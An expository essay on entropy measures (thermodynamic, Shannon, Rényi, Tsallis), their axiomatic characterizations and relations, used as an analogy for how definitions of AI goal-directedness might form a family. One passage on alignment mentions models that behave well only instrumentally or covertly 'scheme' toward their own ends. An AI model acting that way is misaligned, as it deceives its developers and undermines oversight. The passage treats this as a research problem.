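# The family of entropy measures, and whether definitions of goal-directedness could form one

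## What the four entropies are, and why definitions of goals raise the same question

Entropy is the name of several quantities in physics, information theory, statistics and ecology. The oldest describes a physical body and the heat that flows into or out of it. Most of the later ones describe a probability distribution, and measure roughly how spread out it is or how uncertain its outcome is. Four of the best known are thermodynamic entropy, which Rudolf Clausius introduced in 1865, and the entropies of Claude Shannon (1948), Alfréd Rényi (1961) and Constantino Tsallis (1988). Their formulas differ, and their values usually do too, but mathematicians have worked out in detail how they relate. This makes them a useful comparison for the much younger study of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at some outcome. Researchers in that field also have several definitions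 of one word, but they know far less about how the definitions relate.

### Distributions, logarithms and orders

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of something uncertain and gives the probability of each. The probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A bent coin that lands heads four times in five has the distribution (0.8, 0.2). In the formulas below, p stands for the probability of an outcome and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes".

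The natural logarithm of x, written ln x, is the exponent to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition: ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. Two coins have 2 × 2 = 4 joint outcomes, and ln 4 = ln 2 + ln 2, so a measure built on logarithms can give two coins exactly twice the score of one. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and one bit is about 0.693 natural units.

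Rényi and Tsallis each defined an entropy for every value of a number α, called the order and often written q. Both formulas raise each probability to the power α and then add the results. With α = 2, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. The larger was four times the smaller and is now sixteen times it, so it dominates the sum. With α = 0, both become 1, and the sum is the number of outcomes. Rare outcomes therefore get less weight as the order rises.

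### Entropy as a property of a body

Thermodynamic entropy came out of the theory of steam engines. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, traces the steps. By 1854 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Clausius both had the rule that, in an engine running through a reversible cycle, the heat taken in divided by its temperature balances the heat given off divided by *its* temperature. Clausius extended this to any reversible cycle: divide each small amount of heat by the temperature at which it enters, count heat that leaves as negative, and the total around the cycle is zero. It follows that the total between two states A and B is the same along every reversible path. So there must be some quantity S that depends only on the state of the body, and its change is

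S(B) − S(A) = ∫ dQ/T, along a reversible path from A to B,

where dQ is a small amount of heat received and T the absolute temperature. A body that takes in 600 joules this way at a steady 300 kelvin gains 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. Clausius took the name from a Greek word for transformation and deliberately made it sound like "energy".

This definition does not involve probability. Frigg and Werndl (2011) say in *Entropy*, a philosophers' guide to the subject, that the idea of entropy as a measure of disorder, though often used to describe thermodynamic entropy, has no place in thermodynamics proper.

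Probability came in with the attempt to explain heat by the motion of molecules. A gas with a certain volume and temperature could be in any of an enormous number of microstates, meaning complete specifications of where each molecule is and how it moves. Call that number W. Ludwig Boltzmann's work of the 1870s leads to the formula

S = k ln W,

where k, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and converts a pure number into Clausius's units. Boltzmann never wrote the formula down in this form, although it is on his gravestone; Landsman credits Max Planck with that. In 1902 the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs dealt with the more general case, in which some microstates are likelier than others:

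S = −k Σ p ln p.

*On Entropy, Entropy-Like Quantities, and Applications*, a review of the field by Amigó, Keller and Unakafova (2022), notes that if all W microstates are equally likely, each p is 1/W and the formula reduces to k ln W.

### Entropy as a property of a distribution

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, had a different problem in hand: how to reproduce at one place a message sent from another. For that he wanted a measure of how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives, and he arrived at

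H = −Σ p ln p.

This is Gibbs's formula without the constant, and the probabilities no longer have to describe a gas. H can be read as average surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is zero if the outcome is certain and grows as it gets rarer, and H is the average over all outcomes. In practice, H also tells us how briefly we can encode the outcomes. If we measure H in bits and write each outcome as a string of zeros and ones, the best code has an average length of at least H and less than H + 1. Shannon entropy is a property of the whole set of messages a source might send, and it does not measure what any of them means.

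In 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed a cruder measure, the logarithm of the number of alternatives, ln n. It is a special case of Shannon's formula, which gives the same value when all n alternatives are equally likely. Shannon said in 1961 that the mathematician John von Neumann had talked him into the name "entropy", partly because physicists already used the function under that name and partly because nobody really knew what entropy was, so Shannon would win every argument.

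In 1961 Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, looked at the lists of axioms that single out Shannon's formula and found that a modest weakening lets in a whole series of others:

H_α = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α), for α greater than 0 and different from 1.

At α = 1 the expression is zero divided by zero, but as α approaches 1 its value approaches Shannon entropy. Rényi offered this as one reason to call the new quantities entropies. As α falls to 0 the formula gives Hartley's ln n, where n counts only the outcomes that can happen. As α grows without limit it gives the min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the largest probability.

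Tsallis (1988), in *Possible Generalization of Boltzmann-Gibbs Statistics*, came from physics again. Physicists who study multifractals (irregular structures whose parts scale in different ways) routinely work with probabilities raised to a power, and he used the same ingredient to postulate a new entropy:

S_α = (Σ p^α − 1) / (1 − α),

multiplied by a constant such as k when the units matter. His aim was a wider version of statistical mechanics that would contain the Boltzmann–Gibbs theory as the case α → 1.

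Havrda and Charvát had derived the formula twenty-one years earlier, in *Quantification Method of Classification Processes* (1967), as a measure of how finely a classification divides a set. Their version differs by a constant factor that depends on α, which they chose so that an even split into two classes always scores 1. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Leinster lists further appearances of the formula in 1970, 1971 and 1982. He regards "Tsallis entropy" as a misattribution, though the name has stuck.

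Rényi's and Tsallis's formulas contain the same sum, Σ p^α, so for a given order α you can calculate either entropy from the other. When two independent systems are combined, the Rényi entropy of the whole is the sum of the two separate entropies, but this is true of Tsallis entropy only at α = 1.

### Five numbers for one coin

The bent coin from earlier has the distribution (0.8, 0.2). Its entropy, according to five of the definitions, is:

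| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley entropy | ln 2 | 0.693 |
| Shannon entropy | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.500 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 | −ln(0.64 + 0.04) | 0.386 |
| Tsallis entropy of order 2 | 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) | 0.320 |
| Min-entropy | −ln 0.8 | 0.223 |

Thermodynamic entropy is missing from the table because a probability distribution alone has no heat or temperature. If 0.8 and 0.2 were the probabilities of two microstates of a physical system, Gibbs's formula would give 0.500 times k, or about 6.9 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin.

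Each of the five numbers is the right answer to some question about the coin. Hartley's depends only on the number of possible results, which is two. The min-entropy reflects how often the best guess is right, which is 80% of the time. The Tsallis value of 0.32 is the chance that two tosses differ, and the Rényi value of order 2 is minus the logarithm of the chance that they match. Shannon's is the average surprise per toss.

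The coin therefore has five different entropy values, and nobody treats this as a serious problem. Ecologists, who are perhaps the least troubled by it, measure the diversity of a community with the exponentials of the Rényi entropies, which they call Hill numbers and read as an effective number of species. (For the coin, the effective number of outcomes is 2 at order 0, 1.65 at order 1, 1.47 at order 2 and 1.25 at infinite order.) Leinster compares two communities of birds, one with four species but dominated by one of them, and the other with three species in equal numbers. The first is more diverse at order 0, and the second is more diverse at infinite order. He concludes that neither viewpoint is right or wrong, and that different scientists choose different orders for different purposes. His other example is the great apes, which have eight species, although 99.99% of the individuals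 are human. Whether that makes eight kinds of ape or effectively one depends on why one is counting. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) likewise treats the order as a setting that controls sensitivity to rare and dominant species. It uses the Tsallis form where that is more convenient, since for any fixed order the same distribution maximises both the Rényi and Tsallis entropies.

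This tolerance has limits. Leinster argues that nobody should use Tsallis entropy, as it stands, to measure diversity. At order 2, a community of ten equally common species scores 0.90 and a community of a hundred scores 0.99, which hardly conveys a tenfold difference. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, surveyed the generalised measures then in use and sorted them into promising and not so promising. Physicists have argued for decades about whether Tsallis's formula describes real systems. These disputes, though, are about what a given measure is good for. Amigó and colleagues openly sidestep the question of which quantities are "entropies" and which are merely "entropy-like", without weakening their review.

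### What a definition of goal-directedness is for

People often explain behaviour by its goal. A commuter who finds one road closed will take another, which is easiest to predict if you know where she is going. A stone rolling downhill needs no such explanation. A definition of goal-directedness should make this difference precise. Given a system, or a record of its behaviour, the definition should either classify the behaviour as goal-directed or not, or measure how strongly it aims at some outcome, and preferably identify that outcome.

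Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue, have a practical reason to want a definition of goal-directedness. A model may behave well because it has the goal its developers wanted, or because good behaviour is for now a useful means to some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. To predict what such a system will do when circumstances change, researchers would like to know whether it has goals and which ones. The paper also warns that claims of "scheming", where a model covertly works toward ends of its own, are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. Stating such a hypothesis clearly requires a definition of what it means for a model to have a goal.

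Several people have defined goal-directedness, and their definitions are not equivalent. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better than chance a utility function (a number for how much each outcome is wanted) predicts a system's policy (its probability of taking each action in each situation). The entropy in the name is Shannon's, and it is used only to construct the measure. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead defines an agent by its success. The agent must achieve any goal from a certain set, up to a stated complexity, with a probability not too far below the best possible. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation.

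The definitions can easily give different results for the same program. One example is a program that plays superb chess and ignores every request to do anything else. A utility function that rewards winning at chess predicts the program's moves far better than chance, so the program's MEG can be high. But if the set of goals includes booking a flight, the program fails the success-based definition.

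### Three ways to read the disagreement

Perhaps goal-directedness is a single property, and every definition so far gets it wrong in some cases. If so, the chess program is a counterexample to at least one of the definitions, researchers should repair or discard that definition, and the list of candidates should get shorter as the field matures. Someone who thought every measure of uncertainty must satisfy Shannon's axioms would likewise have to see Rényi's other orders as failed measures.

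Or perhaps the word covers separate concepts, and the definitions measure unrelated things. Then it isn't puzzling that the chess program is easy to predict from a goal but bad at following instructions, because there was no reason to expect the two to go together. It would make sense to drop the common word and name each property separately. Frigg and Werndl remark that thermodynamic and Shannon entropy seem at first sight to have nothing to do with each other, and if no one had found a connection, the shared name would be little more than von Neumann's joke. The compendium's five components could support this reading, although one concept can also have five parts.

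The entropies suggest a possibility in between, a family with known relations. Its members are different quantities that no one expects to agree, but they are connected by linking theorems, which are proved statements of when two definitions coincide, how far apart they can be, or whether they rank cases alike. Shannon entropy is the limit of Rényi's as α approaches 1. A simple formula converts Rényi entropy into Tsallis entropy of the same order. Gibbs's formula connects the probabilistic measures to Clausius's, under physical conditions that have to be specified. Results like these let a researcher choose one member for a particular purpose and know what they give up by choosing it. Definitions of goal-directedness would need similar theorems to be a family rather than just a collection.

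*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only reflects how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen to describe it. If that is right, it is a strong argument against treating the definitions as failed attempts at one concept, since there would be no single true value for them to capture. It is a much weaker argument against treating them as a family. The user also chooses the order of a Rényi entropy, but once the order is chosen, the value can be calculated, and so can the effect of choosing a different order.

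## Proofs from axioms that separate Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropy

A characterization theorem lists properties that a measure should have and proves that only one formula, or one class of formulas, has them all. Such theorems exist for Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropy, and their lists overlap so much that changing one property is enough to get from one entropy to another.

### Four conditions that leave only Shannon's formula

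Shannon included a proof of this kind in his 1948 paper, and the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin later gave the list its usual form. Ilić and Stanković (2013), in *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies*, set out his four conditions on a measure H:

1. Continuity: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
2. Maximum: among all distributions over n outcomes, H is largest when the outcomes are equally likely.
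3. Impossible outcomes: adding an outcome of probability zero leaves H as it was.
4. Grouping: if we learn the outcome in two stages, H for the whole equals H for the first stage plus the average H of the second stage, where each result of the first stage counts in proportion to its probability.

Grouping is the condition that matters most, so it's worth working through an example. Take three equally likely outcomes a, b and c. We could learn the outcome all at once. Or we could first learn whether it is c, which has the distribution (2/3, 1/3), and only then, if it isn't c, whether it is a or b. That second question comes up two times in three and amounts to a fair coin toss. Grouping therefore requires that

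H(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = H(2/3, 1/3) + ⅔ H(1/2, 1/2) + ⅓ H(1).

The last term is zero, since a certain outcome carries no uncertainty. Shannon entropy passes this test, and the order-2 entropies of Rényi and Tsallis fail it:

| Measure | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.099 | 0.637 + 0.462 = 1.099 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.099 | 0.588 + 0.462 = 1.050 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.667 | 4/9 + 1/3 = 0.778 |

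The proof that no other formula satisfies the conditions starts with equally likely outcomes. Let L(n) be the entropy of n of them. We can arrange nm equally likely outcomes as n groups of m, so grouping gives L(nm) = L(n) + L(m). By the condition on impossible outcomes, adding one to n equally likely outcomes leaves the entropy at L(n). By the condition on the maximum, no distribution over n + 1 outcomes can have entropy above L(n + 1), so L never decreases as n grows. The only functions that turn products into sums and never decrease are multiples of the logarithm, so L(n) = c ln n. The constant c only sets the unit, so we can take it to be 1.

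Unequal probabilities come next. The bent coin from earlier, with distribution (0.8, 0.2), behaves like a draw from five equally likely tickets, four marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Drawing a ticket settles first the side of the coin and then which of the tickets with that mark it was. By grouping,

ln 5 = H(0.8, 0.2) + 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln 1,

so H(0.8, 0.2) = 1.609 − 1.109 = 0.500, which is the Shannon entropy. The same trick works for any probabilities that are fractions and always gives −Σ p ln p. Continuity then takes care of the irrational ones.

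Shannon assumed only that H grows with n when n outcomes are equally likely, in place of Khinchin's axioms about the maximum and impossible outcomes. Dmitry Faddeev's 1956 proof uses neither version. He assumed that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, that H is continuous for two outcomes, and that grouping holds whenever one outcome splits into two. This makes one step of the proof harder, because it needs a lemma from number theory that Paul Erdős had already proved. Rényi opens his 1961 paper with a much shorter proof of that lemma. *Tsallis entropy and generalized Shannon additivity* (Jäckle and Keller, 2018) points out that continuity can be weakened too, since grouping gives Shannon's formula as long as H is bounded on distributions with two outcomes. The result therefore depends almost entirely on grouping, and anyone who wants a different entropy has to drop or change that axiom.

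### Rényi's change: a different mean

Rényi accepted the other conditions but, as Frigg and Werndl report, was unsure whether grouping should be required. He was surer of additivity, a consequence of grouping, which means that the entropy of two independent systems taken together is the sum of their entropies. Additivity is much weaker than grouping because it doesn't cover cases where the second stage depends on the result of the first.

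Consider what it implies for a single outcome. Two independent outcomes with probabilities p and q occur together with probability pq, and the surprise of the pair should be the sum of the two surprises. If surprise varies continuously with probability, it has to be a multiple of −ln p. The entropy of a whole distribution should then be some average of these surprises. Shannon's is the ordinary weighted average, but there are other means. In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo described a general recipe. Choose a continuous function f that always rises or always falls, apply it to each number, take the ordinary average, and undo f at the end:

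mean of x = f⁻¹(Σ p f(x)).

If f(x) = x, this is the ordinary mean, and if f(x) = ln x, it is the geometric mean.

Most choices of f are incompatible with additivity. Suppose we add an independent system whose outcomes all have the same surprise y. Every surprise in the combined system is then higher by y, so the entropy must also be higher by exactly y. The geometric mean doesn't satisfy this requirement. The geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2, but after adding 5 to both numbers it is about 7.35 rather than 7.

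Rényi's proof finds every f that passes. If shifting all the numbers by y just shifts the mean by y, then f(x) and f(x + y), as functions of x, define the same mean. Two functions do that only if one is a linear function of the other, so

f(x + y) = a(y) f(x) + b(y).

Adding a constant to f doesn't change the mean, so we may assume f(0) = 0, and setting x = 0 shows that b(y) = f(y). But x and y can trade places, so a(y) f(x) + f(y) must equal a(x) f(y) + f(x). Rearranged, this is

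(a(x) − 1) / f(x) = (a(y) − 1) / f(y).

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal some constant k. If k is zero, then a is always 1 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). This makes f a straight line, so the mean is the ordinary mean and the entropy is Shannon's. If k is not zero, substituting back gives a(x + y) = a(x) a(y), so a is an exponential function. So is f, apart from constants that don't affect the mean.

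Applying the exponential f(x) = e^((1 − α)x) to the surprise −ln p gives p^(α − 1), whose average is Σ p·p^(α − 1) = Σ p^α. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 1 − α then undoes f and gives the Rényi entropy of order α.

The requirement that entropy be a *mean* of surprises rules out other additive measures. Rényi noticed that averaging his entropies over several orders gives such measures, for example half the Shannon entropy plus half the order-2 entropy. A much later theorem shows that, under a few further conditions, every additive entropy arises in this way.

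Ilić and Stanković give a version of grouping that holds for Rényi entropy. It combines the second-stage entropies through the exponential mean, with weights proportional to p^α instead of p. In the example with three outcomes, the first-stage probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 have the squares 4/9 and 1/9, so at order 2 the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The second stage then contributes −ln(0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1) = 0.511. Adding the first-stage entropy of 0.588 gives 1.099, the entropy of the full distribution.

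### Tsallis's change: a different sum

Tsallis had postulated his formula, and other people found the axioms afterwards. The ordinary mean stays, and additivity gives way to a rule with an extra term for independent systems A and B:

S(A, B) = S(A) + S(B) + (1 − α) S(A) S(B).

This looks arbitrary until we multiply both sides by 1 − α and add 1:

1 + (1 − α) S(A, B) = [1 + (1 − α) S(A)] × [1 + (1 − α) S(B)].

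The rule is therefore multiplicative, and for single outcomes it requires 1 + (1 − α) times the surprise to be a power of p. If the surprise must also agree with −ln p for outcomes that are almost certain, the power has to be α − 1, so the surprise is (p^(α − 1) − 1) / (1 − α). Its ordinary weighted average is (Σ p^α − 1) / (1 − α), the Tsallis entropy. At order 2 the surprise is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1 however rare the outcome, whereas −ln p has no upper limit.

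For two tosses of the bent coin at order 2, the rule gives 0.32 + 0.32 − 0.32² = 0.538. Order-2 Tsallis entropy is the chance that two trials differ. Here each trial is two tosses, so two trials differ if their first tosses differ, their second tosses differ, or both. Adding 0.32 and 0.32 double-counts the cases where both differ, so the last term subtracts them once.

Two later results make the rule look less tailored to one formula. Jäckle and Keller start from grouping and change only the weights, from p to p^α. In the three-outcome example at order 2, the weight of 2/3 becomes 4/9, so the second stage contributes 4/9 × ½ = 2/9. Adding the first stage's 4/9 gives the correct total of 2/3. They prove that this altered grouping rule gives Tsallis entropy, up to a constant factor, for every positive order except 1 and 2, without assuming continuity, symmetry or a maximum. At order 2 they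 add a mild condition on two-outcome distributions, such as continuity or boundedness, and leave open whether it is necessary.

Enciso and Tempesta (2017), in *Uniqueness and Characterization Theorems for Generalized Entropies*, derive the Tsallis rule instead of assuming it. They consider measures that add up some function of each probability separately, Σ f(p), and assume only that the combined entropy of two independent systems, A and B, is some function of their separate entropies, x and y. Under smoothness assumptions, that function must be x + y + a constant times xy, and the measure must be a Tsallis entropy, with Shannon's as the special case. The core of the argument is that when B is held fixed and the probabilities of A vary, the combined entropy changes linearly with A's entropy. The same is true with A and B exchanged, so the only possible terms are a constant, x, y and xy. Combining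 a system with one whose outcome is certain must leave its entropy unchanged, so the constant term is zero and the coefficients of x and y are 1.

Rényi entropy is not a counterexample, because it is the logarithm of a sum over outcomes rather than a plain sum. Enciso and Tempesta also treat the wider class of entropies that apply a function to such a sum. There too, the entropy of a combined system can be computed from the entropies of its parts only if the sum is, up to constants, Σ p^α. Rényi and Tsallis entropy are thus two ways of expressing this sum.

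### The exact relation between Rényi and Tsallis entropy

That number links them. By the definition of Tsallis entropy, Σ p^α = 1 + (1 − α) S. Putting this into Rényi's formula gives

Rényi = ln(1 + (1 − α) · Tsallis) / (1 − α).

For the bent coin at order 2, Tsallis entropy is 0.32. The relation then gives a Rényi entropy of −ln(1 − 0.32) = −ln 0.68 = 0.386, the same value found earlier.

For any fixed order, the right-hand side rises whenever Tsallis entropy rises. Rényi and Tsallis entropy of the same order therefore rank distributions identically by uncertainty, and the same distribution maximises both. Changing the order can change the ranking. At order 2, the coin is more uncertain than the distribution (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) by both measures, with Rényi entropies of 0.386 and 0.308 and Tsallis entropies of 0.320 and 0.265. At order 1, where both measures become Shannon entropy, the coin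 is less uncertain, with 0.500 against 0.518.

Order-2 Rényi and Tsallis entropy rank distributions the same way, but the amounts differ. Ten tosses of the coin have a Rényi entropy of 3.86, ten times that of one toss, while their Tsallis entropy is 0.98 and would stay below 1 however many tosses were added. This affects any comparison that adds or averages entropies. Suppose one box contains a fair ten-sided die and a two-headed coin, and another contains two fair coins. The average Rényi entropy is higher in the box with the die (1.15 against 0.69), but the average Tsallis entropy is higher in the box with two fair coins (0.50 against 0.45). Either formula will therefore identify the most uncertain distribution, but anyone averaging over cases has to choose between them.

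### What a uniqueness proof is worth

If only one formula meets four reasonable conditions, it's tempting to conclude that this formula is the true measure of uncertainty. Shannon did not argue that way. Right after stating his theorem he remarked that it was "in no way necessary" for his theory, and that he gave it mainly to make his definitions plausible. Their real justification, he wrote, would lie in their implications, by which he meant results such as the limit on how far one can compress a message. Landsman takes a similar line in his 2026 lectures, where Shannon's and Rényi's entropies come in through the probabilities of large fluctuations and the testing of hypotheses. (Shore and Johnson's axioms of 1980 had yet another purpose, to justify maximising entropy as a method of inference.)

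Later work supports Shannon's caution. Amigó and colleagues observe that dropping only the grouping condition allows a broad variety of generalised entropies. A uniqueness proof shows that if you want certain properties, you must use a certain formula, but it can't show that you should want those properties. Leinster says that in his own field, which properties count as desirable depends on one's perspective. His book proves that the Hill numbers are the only measures of diversity with certain properties that are natural in ecology. The theorem also characterizes the Rényi entropies, but he doubts that anyone thinking purely about information would have come up with it.

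The conditional is still informative because people who prefer different entropies can use it to find exactly what they disagree about. For example, supporters of Shannon entropy and order-2 Rényi entropy both accept additivity, but they disagree about whether the second stage of a choice should enter as an ordinary average. That question is much easier to discuss than which formula is "really" entropy.

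### Entropy as information lost

One response is to look for axioms so natural that no one would want to change them. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, get closer to this than most. They measure how much information is lost when a function merges some of a distribution's outcomes. For example, reporting only whether a fair die landed odd or even turns six equally likely outcomes into two, so the loss is ln 6 − ln 2 = ln 3. If a distribution has only two outcomes and one has probability zero, merging them loses nothing, because we already knew which would occur.

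The setting is category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Here the objects are distributions and the maps are functions that merge or relabel outcomes. Baez and colleagues ask three things of a measure of loss, which must never be negative:

- The loss from two steps in succession is the sum of the losses from each step.
- If a coin toss with probability λ decides which of two processes to run, the loss is λ times the loss from one process plus 1 − λ times the loss from the other.
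- A small change in the process makes only a small change in the loss.

In *Information loss and entropy*, Cook (2021) rewords these conditions as composing well, mixing well and being robust. None of them includes a logarithm, but any measure of loss that meets them must be a constant times H(p) − H(q), where H is Shannon entropy, p is the distribution before the function acts and q is the distribution after.

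The proof defines the entropy of a distribution as the loss from merging all its outcomes into one. The condition on successive steps then makes every other loss a difference of two entropies. Together with the coin-toss condition, it also implies grouping, which leads to the logarithm by Faddeev's theorem. The proof therefore still relies on grouping, but derives it from two conditions that are each easier to accept.

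Replacing the weights λ and 1 − λ in the coin-toss condition with λ^α and (1 − λ)^α, with everything else unchanged, makes the loss a difference of Tsallis entropies of order α. Most people would probably find the original weights more natural because they make the loss an ordinary expected value, but that reason for preferring them is not part of the theorem.

The result also depends on the processes being deterministic. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) proves that this measure of loss cannot be extended to random processes while remaining non-negative and adding up over successive steps. For example, suppose the outcome is known at first, then a fair coin is tossed and the result is forgotten. The whole process changes nothing, so its total loss is zero. Forgetting the result loses ln 2, so the toss would need a loss of −ln 2.

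### The structural characterization of August 2026

Lazarev (2026), in *A Structural Characterization of Entropy Functionals*, makes the variation of axioms itself the subject. He separates two choices that the usual formulas run together. For an ordinary list of outcomes, his general entropy is

H = h(g⁻¹(Σ p g(p))).

The function g determines how to average the *probabilities*, and h, which must be decreasing, turns the average probability into an entropy. For the bent coin with g(t) = t, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Taking h to be minus the logarithm gives 0.386, the Rényi entropy of order 2, and taking h to be 1 minus the average gives 0.32, the Tsallis entropy of order 2. On this account, Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order use the same average probability and differ only in h.

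Lazarev's basic demand is that no distribution score higher than its baseline, which for a plain list means the equally likely case. This limits g but not h. The harmonic mean of the probabilities is 1/n for *every* distribution over n possible outcomes, so the demand comes down to using a mean that exceeds the harmonic mean whenever the probabilities are unequal. There is a simple test for it: if g is increasing, g(1/t) must be strictly convex (its graph curves upward), and if g is decreasing, strictly concave. Further requirements then narrow the class step by step, given some conditions of regularity:

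| Requirement added | What remains | Example that the next row excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Some generalised mean, with the baseline as maximum | Any g that passes the test, any decreasing h | Tsallis entropy of order 2 |
| The surprises of single outcomes add up | h is minus the logarithm, g still open | Arctangent entropy |
| The entropies of independent systems add up | Rényi entropies of positive order | Rényi entropy of order 2 |
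| The mean of the surprises is the ordinary one | Shannon entropy | |

The third row also settles a question that Rényi left open. He had proved his result about exponential means for the information gained when one distribution replaces another, a quantity closely related to entropy, but he had not shown which means are possible for entropy itself. Only the means he expected are possible if entropy must be additive, and many more are possible if that requirement is dropped.

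Lazarev introduced the arctangent entropy in the table. It uses the arctangent for g and minus the logarithm for h. For the bent coin it gives 0.424, between the Shannon value and Rényi's at order 2. For two tosses it gives 0.815, but additivity would require 0.849. Lazarev also builds a class of new entropies from integrals. He aims to identify the assumptions behind each choice and doesn't present any of the new entropies as the best one. The arctangent entropy satisfies a list of axioms but seems to have no use yet. It may become useful in statistics, since fitting a model with it gives little weight to extreme ratios between the observed and the predicted probabilities, but Lazarev leaves open whether this makes the estimates more robust.

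## Proof that every additive entropy is an average of Rényi entropies

Averages of Rényi entropies over several orders are additive, unlike Lazarev's arctangent entropy. Every additive measure that meets three further conditions, which few people would dispute, is an average of Rényi entropies. The theorem combines work from *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019), which compares statistical experiments, and *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles* (Gour and Tomamichel, 2020).

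The theorem implies that any additive measure of uncertainty, including any proposed in the future, either is an average of Rényi entropies or violates one of the theorem's other conditions.

### Four conditions and the measures that meet them

The conditions on a measure H, as Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026), in *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, state them, are:

1. Relabelling: renaming the outcomes, or adding outcomes of probability zero, leaves H as it was.
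2. Mixing: shuffling the outcomes at random never lowers H.
3. Additivity: H for two independent systems together is the sum of their separate values.
4. Unit: a fair coin scores ln 2.

Gour and Tomamichel chose conditions of this kind because they were unhappy with the older lists. They saw no evident reason why every sensible measure of uncertainty should obey grouping, and they found Rényi's replacement, the generalised mean, hard to justify in terms of information. They assume neither condition. They don't assume continuity either, but they prove that it follows wherever all the probabilities are positive. Continuity can fail where a probability is zero. For example, Hartley entropy jumps from 0 to ln 2 as soon as a second outcome becomes possible, however unlikely it is.

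Any measure that meets the four conditions has the form

H(P) = ∫ H_α(P) dμ(α), over orders α from 0 to infinity,

where H_α is the Rényi entropy of order α and μ is a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The weights may sit on a single order, on a few, or spread over all of them. Half the Shannon entropy plus half the min-entropy is an example, and gives the bent coin (0.8, 0.2) a value of 0.362. Every such average also meets the conditions, because each Rényi entropy does.

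### Majorization

Mixing means choosing a relabelling of the outcomes at random and then forgetting which one it was. For example, suppose someone tosses the bent coin, swaps heads and tails with probability ¼, and doesn't tell us whether they did. The chance of heads is now 0.8 × ¾ + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.65, so mixing has changed the distribution from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.65, 0.35). We can hardly have become more certain of the result. If mixing can turn a distribution A into a distribution B, mathematicians say that A majorizes B.

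We can quickly test whether A majorizes B by sorting each distribution from the largest probability to the smallest and comparing the running totals. A majorizes B if A's largest probability is at least as large as B's, the sum of A's two largest is at least as large as the sum of B's two largest, and so on. This means that, for every k, someone who can bet on any k outcomes has at least as good a chance of winning with A as with B. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved that this test is equivalent to the definition by mixing.

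Many pairs of distributions fail the test in both directions. Take P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0):

| | Largest | Two largest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

P is ahead after one outcome and behind after two, so neither majorizes the other. The condition on mixing therefore doesn't settle which is more uncertain, and the Rényi entropies disagree:

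| Order | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hartley) | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.950 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Infinity (min-entropy) | 0.511 | 0.693 |

P is more uncertain than Q by Shannon entropy but less uncertain by min-entropy. The ranking flips at an order of about 3.6. Both rankings make sense, since P has more possible outcomes but a single guess at its outcome is right more often. If we take a weighted average of Shannon entropy and min-entropy, the ranking depends on the weights, and P is more uncertain whenever Shannon entropy has more than about 41% of the weight.

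### From one copy to many copies

The proof starts from pairs of distributions that all the Rényi entropies rank in the same order. For example, A = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) has lower Rényi entropy than B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) at every order: 1.099 against 1.386 at order 0, 1.040 against 1.194 at order 1, and 0.693 against 0.916 at infinite order. But A does not majorize B, because A's two largest probabilities sum to 0.75 and B's sum to 0.8.

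Two independent copies of A still do not majorize two independent copies of B, because A's four likeliest joint outcomes have a total probability of 0.625 and B's have 0.64. Three copies of A do majorize three copies of B, because A's running total is never smaller than B's. After eight outcomes, for example, A's total is 0.531 and B's is 0.512.

*Asymptotic majorization of finite probability distributions* (Jensen, 2018) proves that if A has lower Rényi entropy than B at every order, including 0 and infinity, then n copies of A majorize n copies of B for every large enough n.

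The running totals for n copies depend on how many joint outcomes have a probability above a given threshold and on the total probability of those outcomes. As n grows, both quantities change exponentially, and Jensen calculates the rates from the sum Σ p^α as a function of α. This function determines the Rényi entropies, which is why they settle the question. The few most likely joint outcomes dominate the sum when α is high, and the far more numerous unlikely ones dominate it when α is low, so varying α makes it possible to examine every part of the distribution.

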